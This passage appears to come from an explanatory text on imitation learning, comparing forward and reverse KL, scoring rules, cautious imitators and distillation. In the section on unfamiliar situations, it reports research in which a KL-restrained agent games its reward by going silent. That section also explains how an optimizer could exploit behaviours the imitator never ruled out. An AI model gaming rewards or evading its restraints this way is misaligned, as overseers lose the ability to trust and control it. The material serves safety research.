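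Kalavasis and colleagues prove that consistency and breadth are incompatible for every collection of candidate sets that a learner cannot identify from valid examples alone, which includes most interesting collections. The theorem applies to every model that generates one token at a time. It still holds if the learner only has to settle on a fixed set of outputs that contains nothing invalid and misses only finitely many valid strings. Consistency alone is much easier to achieve. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had shown that a learner can eventually produce only valid new strings for any countable collection of candidate sets, and Kalavasis and colleagues show that its chance of failure shrinks exponentially as the amount of data grows.

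These definitions depend only on whether a model can produce a string, however small the probability. Most language models give every string some positive probability, which makes them inconsistent, yet Kalai and Vempala note that errors can still be rare if that probability is small. We therefore learn little from the impossibility theorem about how often a model will err, which the singleton bound estimates. The theorem is more useful for showing that the kind of data matters. If the learner also sees examples labeled invalid, consistency and breadth become compatible for every countable collection. In the example with whole numbers, a single label marking the forbidden number as invalid would be enough, but recordings of a demonstrator contain no such labels.

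### Unfamiliar situations and a later optimizer

An imitator gives some probability to behaviors it never saw in the demonstrations. This is mostly harmless when the imitator acts alone, because it rarely samples any particular one of them, but a reward-seeking agent that a KL penalty holds close to the imitator can seek them out. Suppose the demonstrator never takes the disastrous action C and the imitator gives it a probability of 0.005. The imitator's excess loss is only 0.005 nats. An agent that acts exactly like the imitator has a KL of zero from the imitator but an infinite KL from the demonstrator, because it also takes C with probability 0.005. Training makes KL(demonstrator‖imitator) small and the penalty makes KL(agent‖imitator) small, but together they put no limit on KL(agent‖demonstrator).

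Cohen and colleagues show how much this can leave open for a Bayesian imitator that starts from the universal prior, which favors short programs. For any event that has never happened in the recordings, each hypothesis about the demonstrator has a counterpart that makes identical predictions until the event occurs and then predicts the actions that best pursue the proxy reward. The extra instructions take Δ bits, so the counterpart starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. Because the event has never occurred, both hypotheses fit the recordings equally well, and the ratio of their weights stays the same after any amount of training. An agent that waits for the event and then follows the reward-seeking policy therefore has a KL of at most Δ bits from the imitator. If Δ is 30, the bound is 20.8 nats over the agent's whole life.

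The earlier reply to Krueger's planner no longer works here, because ordinary decisions, however many, are not evidence against a hypothesis that departs from the demonstrator only after something new happens. More recordings help only by increasing the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

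No real network considers every program, so they also tested the idea on a language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and its reward was how positive a separate sentiment model rated the student's replies. The language model Mixtral played the student and also served as the imitator that restrained the agent. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for an episode of 256 tokens. It learned to say nothing, because the student then gave empty replies, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, at 0.5. Agents with the 20-nat budget did this reliably, and those with the 10-nat budget did it some of the time. Both used most of their budget early to switch to silence, and staying silent after that used very little.

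A budget of 10 nats allows behavior that the imitator produces about once in 22,000 conversations (e^10 ≈ 22,026). Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one recorded teacher in 22,000 kept silent in this way, so the imitator probably assigns silence too high a probability. A language model judge preferred the unmodified imitator to the 20-nat agent in 89% of pairs. Silence did not become rarer when conversations were longer and the budget stayed the same, which suggests that developers should watch the total KL rather than the KL per token. The experiment supports the idea that an optimizer can amplify a simple behavior that the imitator never ruled out. It does not test whether policies with nearly maximal reward are simple, which the catastrophic version of the argument requires.

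### An imitator that asks

An imitator that could tell when its recordings are no guide could ask for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, design one. It keeps a weight on every model of the demonstrator that it considers possible, and at each step it does the following:

1. It lists the models that are still plausible. A model stays on the list if its weight is at least a small fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
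2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any listed model gives it.
3. It uses whatever probability remains to hand the decision to the demonstrator, and learns from the answer.

Suppose two models remain plausible at the junction, one forecasting (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the other (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The imitator goes straight with probability 0.6, right with 0.2 and left with 0.1, and asks with the remaining 0.1. If a car slides onto a verge that no recorded driver has visited, and one model is sure the driver would brake while another is sure the driver would accelerate, every action gets probability zero and the imitator always asks. (A car sliding at speed may not have time for the answer, a difficulty outside the theory.)

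The theory assumes that the true demonstrator is among the models. The true model then stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. While it is on the list, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would, so it never takes an action on its own that the demonstrator would never take. The imitator may never stop asking altogether, but it asks less and less, because the expected sum, over all time, of the cube of the probability of asking is finite. The main theorem covers events that are unlikely but possible under the demonstrator. If the true model stays on the list, then over any fixed number of steps the imitator's probability of such an event goes to zero as the demonstrator's does.

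The guarantee for unlikely events is numerically very weak. With three actions, w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, the bound over 1,000 steps drops below 1 only if the demonstrator's probability of the event is below about e^(−416,000,000). The method can do far better than its bounds. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated a travel agent choosing restaurants for three fussy clients, with about half a million models of the agent's taste. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator queried the agent about 490 times per run, and no client quit.

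The same construction closes the gap in the KL penalty. Since the cautious imitator's probabilities never exceed the demonstrator's, an agent's KL from the imitator is at least as large as its KL from the demonstrator, and any limit on the first also limits the second. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* calls this principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The agent may then have no acceptable action, so it has to be able to stop and ask. Nobody has yet found a tractable way to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model. A collection of separately trained models could stand in for the list of plausible ones, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, because the collection might leave out the one model that matters.

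## What the log loss selects when the model cannot match the demonstrator

The model that had to give left and right turns equal probability at the junction could do no better than (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), even with unlimited recordings. That forecast has the smallest forward KL from the drivers' distribution of any in the model's class.

The same holds for other model classes. As recordings accumulate, a model's average log loss approaches the demonstrator's entropy plus the forward KL. Only the second term depends on the model, so training settles on the member of the class with the lowest forward KL. The Stanford lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) call this member the *KL projection* of the true distribution onto the model class. Their convergence theorem requires a single member with the lowest forward KL and some smoothness conditions.

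*Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) traces the result to Huber, who proved in 1967 that maximum likelihood still converges when the model is wrong. Akaike noticed in the early 1970s that the limit is the point of smallest KL divergence, and Halbert White developed the theory in 1982. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) argues that this point is the procedure's real target, and warns of danger if the scientist wanted something else. Developers of an imitator want it to behave like the demonstrator, but the nearest distribution in forward KL can behave very differently.

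### One bell curve and an obstacle

Suppose an obstacle stands at position 0 on a road. Half the drivers pass it on the left, at −1, and half on the right, at +1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each position. A car hits the obstacle if it passes within 0.5 of the center, and these drivers hit it about once in 3.5 million passes. The imitator can output only a single bell curve, with any mean and variance.

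As with the steering angles, the log loss is lowest when the curve has the drivers' mean and variance, which are 0 and 1² + 0.1² = 1.01. The imitator with the lowest log loss therefore centers its passes on the obstacle and hits it on 38% of them. The table compares this imitator with one that copies only the drivers who pass on the right.

| Imitator | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) | Total variation | Hits the obstacle |
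|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 1.01 | 1.61 | 18.2 | 0.76 | 38% |
| Mean +1, standard deviation 0.1 | 99.3 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.00003% |

The second imitator has a large forward KL because every driver who passes on the left is 20 standard deviations from the imitator's mean. Each one adds about 20²/2 = 200 nats, and half the drivers go left, so the average is about 100 nats. Reverse KL averages over the imitator's own passes instead. These are all on the right, where the imitator's density is twice the drivers', so the reverse KL is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

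A peak in a distribution is called a *mode*. Forward KL is *mode-covering* because it heavily penalizes an imitator for missing anything the demonstrator does. Reverse KL is *mode-seeking* because it heavily penalizes an imitator for doing things the demonstrator does not do. Total variation also favors the one-sided imitator here. Total variation equals the worst regret over rewards between 0 and 1, so the log loss has selected the imitator with the larger worst-case regret.

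Fixing the curve's standard deviation at 0.1 makes the result worse. The log loss is still lowest at mean 0, where the forward KL is 49.3 nats and the car hits the obstacle almost every time. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) uses this case as its motivating example, with a racecar driver in place of the drivers here.

An imitator like this can look well estimated. With the mean held at 0, the fitted variance has a standard error of only 0.02 after 100 recorded passes, by the formula for misspecified models in the Stanford notes. The textbook formula, which assumes that the drivers' actions follow a bell curve, gives 0.14. The developers could not learn from either standard error that the car is aimed at the obstacle.

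Ke and colleagues also checked the contrast in two tiny environments, where they could compute the divergences exactly for every policy. In one, the expert chooses a or b with equal probability and never chooses c. The learner can always choose a, always choose b, or use a mixed policy that chooses a and b with probability ε each and c otherwise. Minimizing forward KL selected the mixed policy, and minimizing reverse KL selected a pure one. Each pure policy has infinite forward KL because it never chooses one of the expert's two actions. The mixed policy's forward KL is finite, and is only 3.9 nats even at ε = 0.01, when the policy chooses c 98% of the time.

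Their larger experiments are less informative about the issue because the demonstrators in the simulated robot tasks had only one mode, and training became reliable only after the researchers mixed some of the true reward into the learner's objective. The reverse-KL method did better than a standard adversarial method on three of six robots and about as well on the rest.

### Getting around the middle

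Developers cannot compute reverse KL from recordings alone, so Ke and colleagues estimate it with a classifier trained to distinguish the imitator's behavior from the expert's, or by querying an expert during training. The estimate is least reliable for rare behavior, because a finite set of recordings cannot show which actions the expert would never take.

They also suggest keeping the log loss and adding a penalty for things the expert is known to avoid, such as hitting obstacles. This seems more practical, although developers have to think of every such thing in advance.

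A richer model class removes the problem. An imitator that can output two bell curves can match the drivers exactly, which makes forward and reverse KL both zero. *BayesFP* (2026) describes a more flexible robot policy, trained on 20 demonstrations of putting a toy into one of two mugs, split evenly between them. The policy learned to use both mugs. Matching the demonstrations did not restrict it to the right-hand mug, the only one then wanted, and instructing the robot in words did not reliably do so either, so *BayesFP* added a penalty for approaching the other mug.

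Changing what the imitator predicts can also work. In *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (2026), a network chooses a side for each obstacle, and an optimizer then computes the motion under safety constraints. The expert solves a separate optimization problem for every combination of sides, or 2^N problems for N obstacles, and the network reduces these to a bounded number. When the network is unsure between left and right, it still proposes one of them rather than an average.

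### A robot that can only copy the failures

In the obstacle example, the model class contained an acceptable imitator, and minimizing reverse KL would have selected it. Christiano's *Against mimicry* describes a case where changing the direction of the KL does not help. The post considers a "copycat", an AI that predicts what its user would do and does it.

A person is teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in about 3 seconds 95% of the time, and the pile collapses the other 5%. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs 10 seconds. It can also make the pile collapse in much the same way as the person.

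With the outcomes ordered as quick stack, collapse and slow stack, the person's distribution is p = (0.95, 0.05, 0). If the robot lets the pile collapse with probability f, its distribution is (0, f, 1 − f). The forward KL is infinite for every f because the robot never stacks quickly, so the log loss, taken literally, ranks all these robots equally.

In practice a model gives every outcome some small probability. Suppose its forecast always has 0.001 on the quick stack, a figure that training cannot change. The forward KL is then

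$$0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.001}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.999f}$$

Only the second term depends on f, and it falls as f rises. A robot that fails as often as the person, with f = 0.05, has a forward KL of 6.51 nats, while one that always fails has a forward KL of 6.36 nats. Stacking the blocks slowly does not lower the forward KL, because the person never does it.

Reverse KL also selects the robot that always fails. Its value for that robot is ln 20 = 3.00 nats, and it is infinite for any robot that ever stacks slowly, which the person never does. Under either direction of KL, the selected robot follows the person's distribution restricted to the outcomes that the robot can produce. If the person had stacked slowly in 0.1% of trials, the selected robot would still fail 0.05/0.051, or 98%, of the time.

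Christiano adds that failing every time makes the robot as hard as possible to distinguish from the person. This is true, but for a judge who sees one trial, a robot that fails 5% of the time is equally hard to distinguish. In both cases, the total variation distance is 0.95 and the judge's best guess is right 97.5% of the time.

The copycat is attractive for safety because it would never do anything its user wouldn't do, which rules out elaborate plots to seize power. Christiano concludes that we have no such guarantee for an imitator that cannot match the user, and that we would not want one, since the behavior we want from this robot is something the person never does. The robot's behavior depends on how the system approximates an objective it cannot meet. Christiano considers it sensible to fall back on maximizing either a goal inferred from the person's behavior or a rater's score for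 how well the robot reproduces the intended behavior. He still hopes for a repaired form of imitation, because maximization has its own problems.

### Replies to the block-stacking case

If the robot's slowness is physical, a simple solution is for the person to operate the robot by remote control, which Christiano proposes in the same post in response to a different objection. Someone working through the robot's arms cannot stack blocks in 3 seconds either, so the recordings will contain slow stacks.

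Remote control doesn't help if the limit is in the model. One participant in an online discussion of the post doubted that limited capacity would matter much, and proposed the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Suppose the developers set the distance between a quick and a slow stack at 1 and the distance from either to a collapse at 10. A robot that always fails is then 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 from the demonstrator, while one that stacks slowly 95% of the time is 0.95 away. Minimizing this distance favors the desired robot, but only because the developers chose sensible distances. The participant acknowledged that there may be no good metric for outputs like written answers to questions.

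Christiano later explained that the post was mostly about imitating an *amplified* agent, such as the person assisted by the model in Hubinger's imitative amplification. That agent's abilities grow with every round until a model of fixed size cannot match them. The argument is therefore more convincing for amplification than for ordinary imitation of people, where developers can often use a larger model.

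Another critic asked why a good approximation to ideal prediction would not be enough, since it would learn every human ability it can. To this critic, complaining that the imitator should just solve the task amounts to wishing for a better kind of safe AI. The critic granted that an imitator with a bad approximation or too little data could fail as the robot does. The block-stacking case is hard to dismiss on those grounds, because the robot can already stack blocks and the loss steers it away from doing so.

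In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes changing the demonstrator's behavior. An evaluator model tries to tell the robot's attempts from the person's, and each tries to look like the other, though the person must still complete the task. The person would learn to stack slowly, giving a distribution such as (0, 0.05, 0.95), which the robot can match exactly. In the obstacle example, the equivalent remedy is to ask every driver to pass on the right.

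The scheme can only teach what lies in the "intersection" of the two sets of abilities. If the person can only walk and the machine can only crawl, they share no way of moving, although both can move. Christiano's companion post, *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, describes a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the AI player cannot learn to. An evaluator may therefore learn that anyone who collects a star is human. Training the AI player against that evaluator makes it try to collect stars and score badly, even if it could have matched the human's score by other means. The human should stop collecting stars and let the evaluator learn again. Christiano points out that researchers already do something like this informally when they choose tasks that can be performed by methods their systems can copy.

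### The same obstacle under the quadratic score

Because strictly proper rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently, they can also select different imitators from the same model class. The obstacle shows how much this can matter. The Brier score has a version for continuous quantities, the quadratic score, with loss

$$-2q(y)+\int q(x)^2\,dx$$

when a driver passes at y. Its excess is the integral of (p − q)². Among all single bell curves, the lowest expected loss belongs to one centered on +1 or −1, with a standard deviation of 0.196.

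| Imitator | Excess log loss | Excess quadratic loss | Hits the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 1.01 (best by log loss) | 1.61 | 1.21 | 38% |
| Mean +1, standard deviation 0.196 (best by quadratic score) | 25.6 | 1.04 | 0.5% |

The quadratic score favors an imitator that covers only half the drivers because its penalty for missing one is bounded. When a driver passes on the left, the second imitator's quadratic loss is 1.44, however small the probability it assigned to that position, whereas its log loss is about 51 nats. *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence* (2026) recommends a family of scores because this boundedness protects against outliers. Unlike reverse KL, the quadratic score needs only recordings, so developers could train on it.

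This evidence does not show that the quadratic score is the safer rule, because neither formula includes the obstacle. If the road were clear and the developers wanted an imitator that used the road's full width, the quadratic score would give the bad result instead.

*Optimal probabilistic forecasts* (2020) explains that every proper scoring rule leads in the limit to equally good forecasts when the model is correct, but that this cannot be assumed when the model is misspecified. In *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, Patton (2019) shows that the ranking of two forecasts does not depend on the choice of proper scoring rule if both models are correct, neither contains estimation error, and one forecaster knows everything the other does. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking may change. Patton illustrates this with real data on US inflation forecasts. By squared error, the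 Federal Reserve staff's forecasts beat those of professional forecasters, which beat those of consumers. The rankings change under other losses that also have the true mean as their optimum but penalize errors in one direction more heavily. Patton advises telling forecasters exactly which loss will be used to judge them.

### Training language models on other rules

Shao and colleagues compared the log, Brier and spherical scores on language models, applying each score to one token at a time. Among translation and summarization models trained from scratch, those using the log score learned fastest and gave the best results on all three datasets. Those using the Brier score did worst.

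Shao and colleagues suggest that the log loss gives larger gradients early in training, and a short calculation supports this. If an untrained model gives the correct token a probability of 1 in 50,000, the gradient with respect to the network's output for that token, before normalization, is close to 1 for the log loss and about 0.00004 for the Brier score. They also mention that they took their training settings from earlier work with the log loss, which would have favored it.

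The order reversed when the researchers trained models with the log score first and then switched to another score, keeping the total number of steps the same. On English-to-German translation, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 27.61 to 28.01 with the Brier score and 28.07 with the spherical score. The gains were larger when they trained LLaMA-7B, an open language model, to follow instructions. Its translation scores averaged more than 3 points higher with either alternative than with the log score.

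The Brier score, the spherical score and BLEU improved during this extra training, but the log score got much worse. A model that could represent the human translators exactly could have improved on all four at once, whereas this one's log loss had to rise for the other scores to improve. BLEU is a doubtful measure of imitation, however, because Shao and colleagues generated their translations by searching for highly probable sentences, so it mostly reflects the top of the model's distribution.

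They also found that the alternatives are weak at controlling small probabilities. Developers often train on a slightly blurred target, which gives every token a little probability to prevent overconfidence. If the target spreads 10% of the probability evenly over 100 tokens, a model that stays certain of the true token has an infinite log loss, but the Brier score penalizes it by only 0.0099 and the spherical score by 0.0001. On ten translation tasks, models first trained with blurred targets fell from 33.91 BLEU to 33.63 when training continued with the plain Brier score. They reached 34.49 when the Brier target was also blurred and a log penalty was restored for tokens with too little probability.

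*Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (Jiang, Zang and Yu, 2026) reports the same pattern in a different kind of language model, which starts from random noise and refines it into text. At each stage the model predicts token probabilities and uses them as weights to average the tokens' vectors. Many different predictions give the same average, so squared error on the vectors is the same for all of them, as with squared error on steering angles. Jiang and colleagues instead applied the Brier score to the token probabilities. With the same pretrained models and the same budget for further training, the Brier score led to better generated text on two standard datasets than either squared error on the vectors or the log loss.

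Their main measure was the perplexity of the generated text, which is low when another language model finds the text easy to predict. It penalizes strange output but not the omission of much of what people write, so it tends to favor mode-seeking models, as reverse KL does. Both this study and the one by Shao and colleagues used models pretrained with the log loss, so neither supports replacing the log loss from the start of training.

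*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) describes models that predict continuous vectors instead of tokens. The likelihood of a vector is intractable for these models, so they cannot be trained with the log loss. They are trained instead with the *energy score*, a strictly proper scoring rule that extends the continuous ranked probability score to several dimensions. The energy score gives credit for near misses, and this affects which imperfect model it selects.

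## Probability on behavior nobody demonstrated

The car aimed at the obstacle because a single bell curve fitted to two peaks has to put probability between them. Discrete actions have no in-between values, but a model that outputs a separate probability for each action will still do things nobody demonstrated if it is too small for its task, even with unlimited recordings.

A model trained with log loss to imitate people may confuse two contexts. Suppose people always complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" and "The largest city in Australia is" with "Sydney", and the two sentences are equally common. If the model cannot tell the openings apart, its log loss is lowest when it gives each city a probability of one half after either opening. It then calls Sydney the capital half the time. This error can occur even if the training data contains both sentences a million times.

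A model may also have too little memory. Suppose drivers can reach a depot by turning left at both of two junctions (LL) or right at both (RR), and half take each route. Turning left at one junction and right at the other leads to a locked gate. The junctions look identical and the model's only input is the current camera image, so its choice at the second junction cannot depend on its choice at the first. The table compares the memoryless model with the lowest log loss and the one with the lowest reverse KL.

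| | Drivers | Lowest log loss | Lowest reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| RR | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| LR | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| RL | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Forward KL (nats) | 0 | 0.69 | infinite |
| Reverse KL (nats) | 0 | infinite | 0.69 |
| Total variation | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The model with the lowest log loss goes left half the time at each junction, as the drivers do, and ends at the gate on half its trips. It gives each demonstrated route half its true probability, so its excess loss is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. At this loss, the earlier bound, 1 − e^(−K), limits undemonstrated driving to half the trips, and the model reaches that limit.

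Developers could not detect the problem from the total loss of 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39 nats per trip, because a perfect imitator of drivers who chose at random at each junction would have the same loss.

### What omission and addition cost

Forward KL averages over the demonstrator's actions, so giving probability to an action the demonstrator never takes raises the loss only by leaving less for the others. If an imitator moves a fraction ε of its probability to such actions, taking it proportionally from the rest, the excess loss is −ln(1 − ε), or about ε when ε is small. But if it gives zero probability to a demonstrated action, the loss is infinite whenever that action occurs. The table shows both cases, along with milder versions of each.

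| Imitator's departure from the demonstrator | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Gives 1% to an action the demonstrator never takes | 0.010 | infinite |
| Gives 1% to an action the demonstrator takes once in a million times | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| Gives one in a million to an action the demonstrator takes 1% of the time | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| Gives nothing to an action the demonstrator takes 1% of the time | infinite | 0.010 |

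The same asymmetry affects how training adjusts a model. A language model computes a score for each token, and a function called the softmax exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum to get probabilities. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, give the gradient of each KL with respect to these scores. For token v, the forward KL gradient is q(v) − p(v), and the reverse KL gradient is

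$$q(v)\left[\ln\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}-KL(q\|p)\right]$$

Suppose the model gives a token a probability of 0.0001 and the demonstrator gives it one in a billion. The gradient of the forward KL with respect to the token's score is about 0.0001. If the overall KL is small, the reverse KL gradient is about 0.0012, which pushes the score down more than eleven times as hard.

The gradient of the log loss on an undemonstrated token shrinks with the token's probability, so training pushes the token down less as it becomes rarer. The probability never reaches zero, because softmax outputs are always positive. If nearly all of a 50,000-token vocabulary is unsuitable at each step, and each unsuitable token has a probability of one in ten million, their total probability is still about 0.5% per step.

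### Mixing forward and reverse cross-entropy

An early attempt to correct the asymmetry came from Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MIXCE*. Their objective adds a reverse cross-entropy to the usual log loss:

$$-\eta\,E_{x\sim p}[\ln q(x)]-(1-\eta)\,E_{x\sim q}[\ln p(x)]$$

The second term samples text from the model and penalizes the model for anything humans would be unlikely to write. Used alone, it would train the model to produce only the text humans are most likely to write, so the weight η keeps some of the log loss.

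Computing the second term requires knowing p, so Zhang and colleagues began with an artificial language whose p they knew. Each word depended only on the one before, and in one version half of all word pairs were forbidden. They trained a small neural network on 50,000 sequences and measured how much probability it gave to forbidden pairs. The table shows the total probability of forbidden words at each step, calculated from their averages, and the network's Jensen–Shannon divergence from the true language, a symmetric measure that cannot exceed 0.693 nats.

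| Objective | Forbidden words (vocabulary of 20) | Divergence | Forbidden words (vocabulary of 1,000) | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.14% | 0.0007 | 44% | 0.293 |
| Reverse KL | 0.007% | 0.136 | 0.06% | 0.685 |
| Mixture of the two KLs | 0.05% | 0.0005 | 43% | 0.291 |
| MixCE, approximated without p | 0.13% | 0.0007 | 44% | 0.292 |

Reverse KL almost eliminated forbidden words, but the resulting models were much further from the true language. If the network could represent the language exactly, both KLs would be lowest at the same point, so the gap must come from the network's limits or from difficulties in training. Mixing the two KLs worked best with 20 words but hardly helped with 1,000.

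Since p is unknown for human text, Zhang and colleagues approximate the reverse term. Their approximation multiplies the usual gradient for each recorded token by η + (1 − η)q, where q is the probability the model gave that token. The result is the gradient of a mixture of the log score and the linear score, and the linear score is improper. At the junction where drivers go straight, right and left with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the optimum for η = 0.5 is about (0.68, 0.25, 0.07). Even with unlimited data and capacity, this objective would therefore overstate the probability of the most common action.

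Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with either the log loss or MixCE, and human raters compared pairs of continuations. Raters preferred MixCE on two of three kinds of text. On Wikipedia text, 135 judgments favored MixCE, 85 favored the log loss and 95 were ties. On web text, 139 favored MixCE, 79 favored the log loss and 97 were ties. Short stories had no clear winner, with 111 judgments for MixCE, 119 for the log loss and 85 ties.

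However, MixCE made the model worse at predicting human text, raising the large GPT-2's loss on Wikipedia by 0.25 nats per token. Since the approximation barely reduced forbidden words in the artificial language, sharper distributions probably account for most of the raters' preference. Zhang and colleagues found that the usual way of sharpening, truncating the distribution when sampling, brought the log-loss models roughly level with MixCE on automatic measures of text quality. They did not ask raters to compare the truncated versions.

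### Cutting off the tail

*Top-k sampling* keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step. *Top-p sampling*, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both set the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescale those of the kept tokens to sum to 1. This removes the softmax's long tail of unsuitable tokens, but also removes any of the demonstrator's behavior that falls in that tail.

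In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured that loss as the share of human-written tokens that truncation would have excluded. They tested five open models on fiction, news and Wikipedia articles. Averaged over the models, top-k sampling excluded 18.1% of these tokens at k = 10 and 8.1% at k = 50. Top-p sampling excluded 8.0% at p = 0.9 and 3.9% at p = 0.95. Content words were excluded more often than grammatical words.

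A fixed probability floor, which drops a token only if its own probability is below a threshold, did better. It keeps many tokens when the model spreads probability widely and few when the model concentrates it. With a floor of 0.0003, it excluded 4.2% of human-written tokens, compared with 8.8% for top-p sampling at 0.9 in the same analysis.

The tail that top-p sampling removed held about 8% of the models' probability, and 8.8% of human choices fell there. So the models did not, overall, give the tail too much probability, at least in contexts written by people. Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that this match does not prove the models are well calibrated. A model can give the tail the right total probability but spread it over the wrong words, as the imitator did with the birthdays it had never seen. That would explain why truncation improves text even though people choose words from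 the tail about as often as the models would.

Truncation doesn't help the memoryless car, because its two turns each have a probability of one half. Truncation would help only if it kept a single action, and then the car would always take the same route. Confusing Canberra with Sydney causes the same problem, because the wrong answer is as probable as the right one.

Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Decoding as Direct Metrics Optimization*, propose correcting the probabilities of whole sequences instead of single steps. They choose measurable properties of text, such as how much it repeats itself, and compute their averages over human text. Among the distributions with the same averages, they look for the one with the lowest reverse KL from the trained model. They can compute this KL because it involves the model's probabilities, not the demonstrator's. The solution multiplies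 the model's probability for each sequence by a weight that depends on the chosen properties. In practice, they draw several candidates from the model and pick one with probability proportional to its weight.

For the car, the developers could measure whether the two turns match, which they do on every recorded trip. Of the distributions with that property, the closest to the original model's is LL half the time and RR half the time, exactly what the drivers do. Ji and colleagues prove that the log loss on human text falls by the reverse KL between the corrected distribution and the original model, which is ln 2 here. However, the developers have to think of measuring this property. A team that measured only the share of left turns would find that the model's share already equaled the drivers' and would change nothing.

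### When the demonstrator is another model

Unlike a human writer, a language model can compute the probability of a sentence, so a teacher model can score the student's own text. This makes reverse KL practical in on-policy distillation. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version, in which the student's reward for each token is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. If the teacher had learned the routes to the depot, a student that turned right after turning left would get an extremely low reward.

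*Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared reverse KL with supervised fine-tuning on three pairs of teacher and student, using ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap between a model's answer and a reference answer. Reverse KL raised the average score from 15.1 to 18.1 for the smallest student, from 22.0 to 24.0 for the next and from 26.9 to 28.4 for the third. But the two methods also differ in how much the student learns from each step, because supervised fine-tuning uses one recorded token and reverse KL uses the teacher's whole distribution.

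Piskorz and colleagues separated these factors by varying the direction of the KL, the learning rate and whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text. The student received the teacher's whole distribution in every condition. Averaged over medical, scientific and arithmetic problems, forward KL reached 71–73% accuracy in every condition, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. Forward KL also gave larger gains in the chance that at least one of several attempts was right, which depends on how varied the attempts are. Training on its own text helped the student generalize to harder arithmetic problems with either KL.

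Other comparisons favor reverse KL. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) cites matched mathematical tests in which reverse KL gained 2.45 points on average, although in one setting responses became much longer and less varied. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, a 1.7-billion-parameter student solved 67.8% of the problems in a standard mathematics test with reverse KL and 67.2% with forward KL. Both divergences were computed on the student's own text.

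Jin and colleagues also found that the teacher's distribution was spread widely (an entropy of at least 1 nat) at 18.5% of the tokens it wrote, compared with 6.8% for the reverse-KL student. When they kept reverse KL throughout and added forward KL wherever the teacher was uncertain, accuracy rose to 68.7%, and the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts rose from 84.8% to 87.6%. This suggests that the options reverse KL had removed were useful.

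Li and colleagues instead raise the teacher's probabilities to a power that depends on the teacher's uncertainty, then rescale them. Their ROUGE-L scores improved further, to 21.6 for the smallest student. But for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a teacher with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), their formula gives a power of about 11, and the student's ideal distribution then puts 99.95% on the first option. A student's answers can therefore overlap more with a reference even as it stops doing most of what the teacher does.

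Reverse KL can also require more information from the teacher. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) studies how close training can get to the best available student when none can match the teacher. If the student writes the text and the teacher gives only the probability of each token the student chose, training may need far more text than if the teacher gives its whole distribution, because the student may never try the tokens to which the teacher gives high probability. If the teacher writes the text, those tokens appear in it, and the teacher's probability for each token it wrote is enough.

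Liu and colleagues prove that common training objectives can also settle on the wrong student. In their example, a bad student often reaches a situation that a good student would almost never reach but would handle badly. Comparing the two on the bad student's text makes the good one look worse, so training keeps the bad one. Their remedy is to give less weight to situations that the candidate would reach less often than the student that wrote the text.

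Recordings of people show which action occurred but not its probability, so none of these methods applies to them directly. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, avoid using probabilities by training a second model, a discriminator, to tell the student's answers from the teacher's and rewarding the student when the discriminator mistakes its answers for the teacher's. A student with 14 billion parameters scored about as well as its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, in an automatic evaluation of chat answers. The same approach could use human text, though, like the classifier of Ke and colleagues, it would be unreliable for rare behavior.

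### Training on the best of several candidates

*Explorative Modeling* (Gladstone, Ji and Du, 2026) trains a model without probabilities or a discriminator. The model generates K candidates for each recorded example and trains only on the closest. Suppose the memoryless car draws a random number before the trip and can use it at both junctions. Ordinary training pairs each number with LL as often as with RR, so the number carries no information about which way to turn. If training uses only the closest candidate, some numbers come to produce LL and others RR, so the two turns match even though the car doesn't remember the first.

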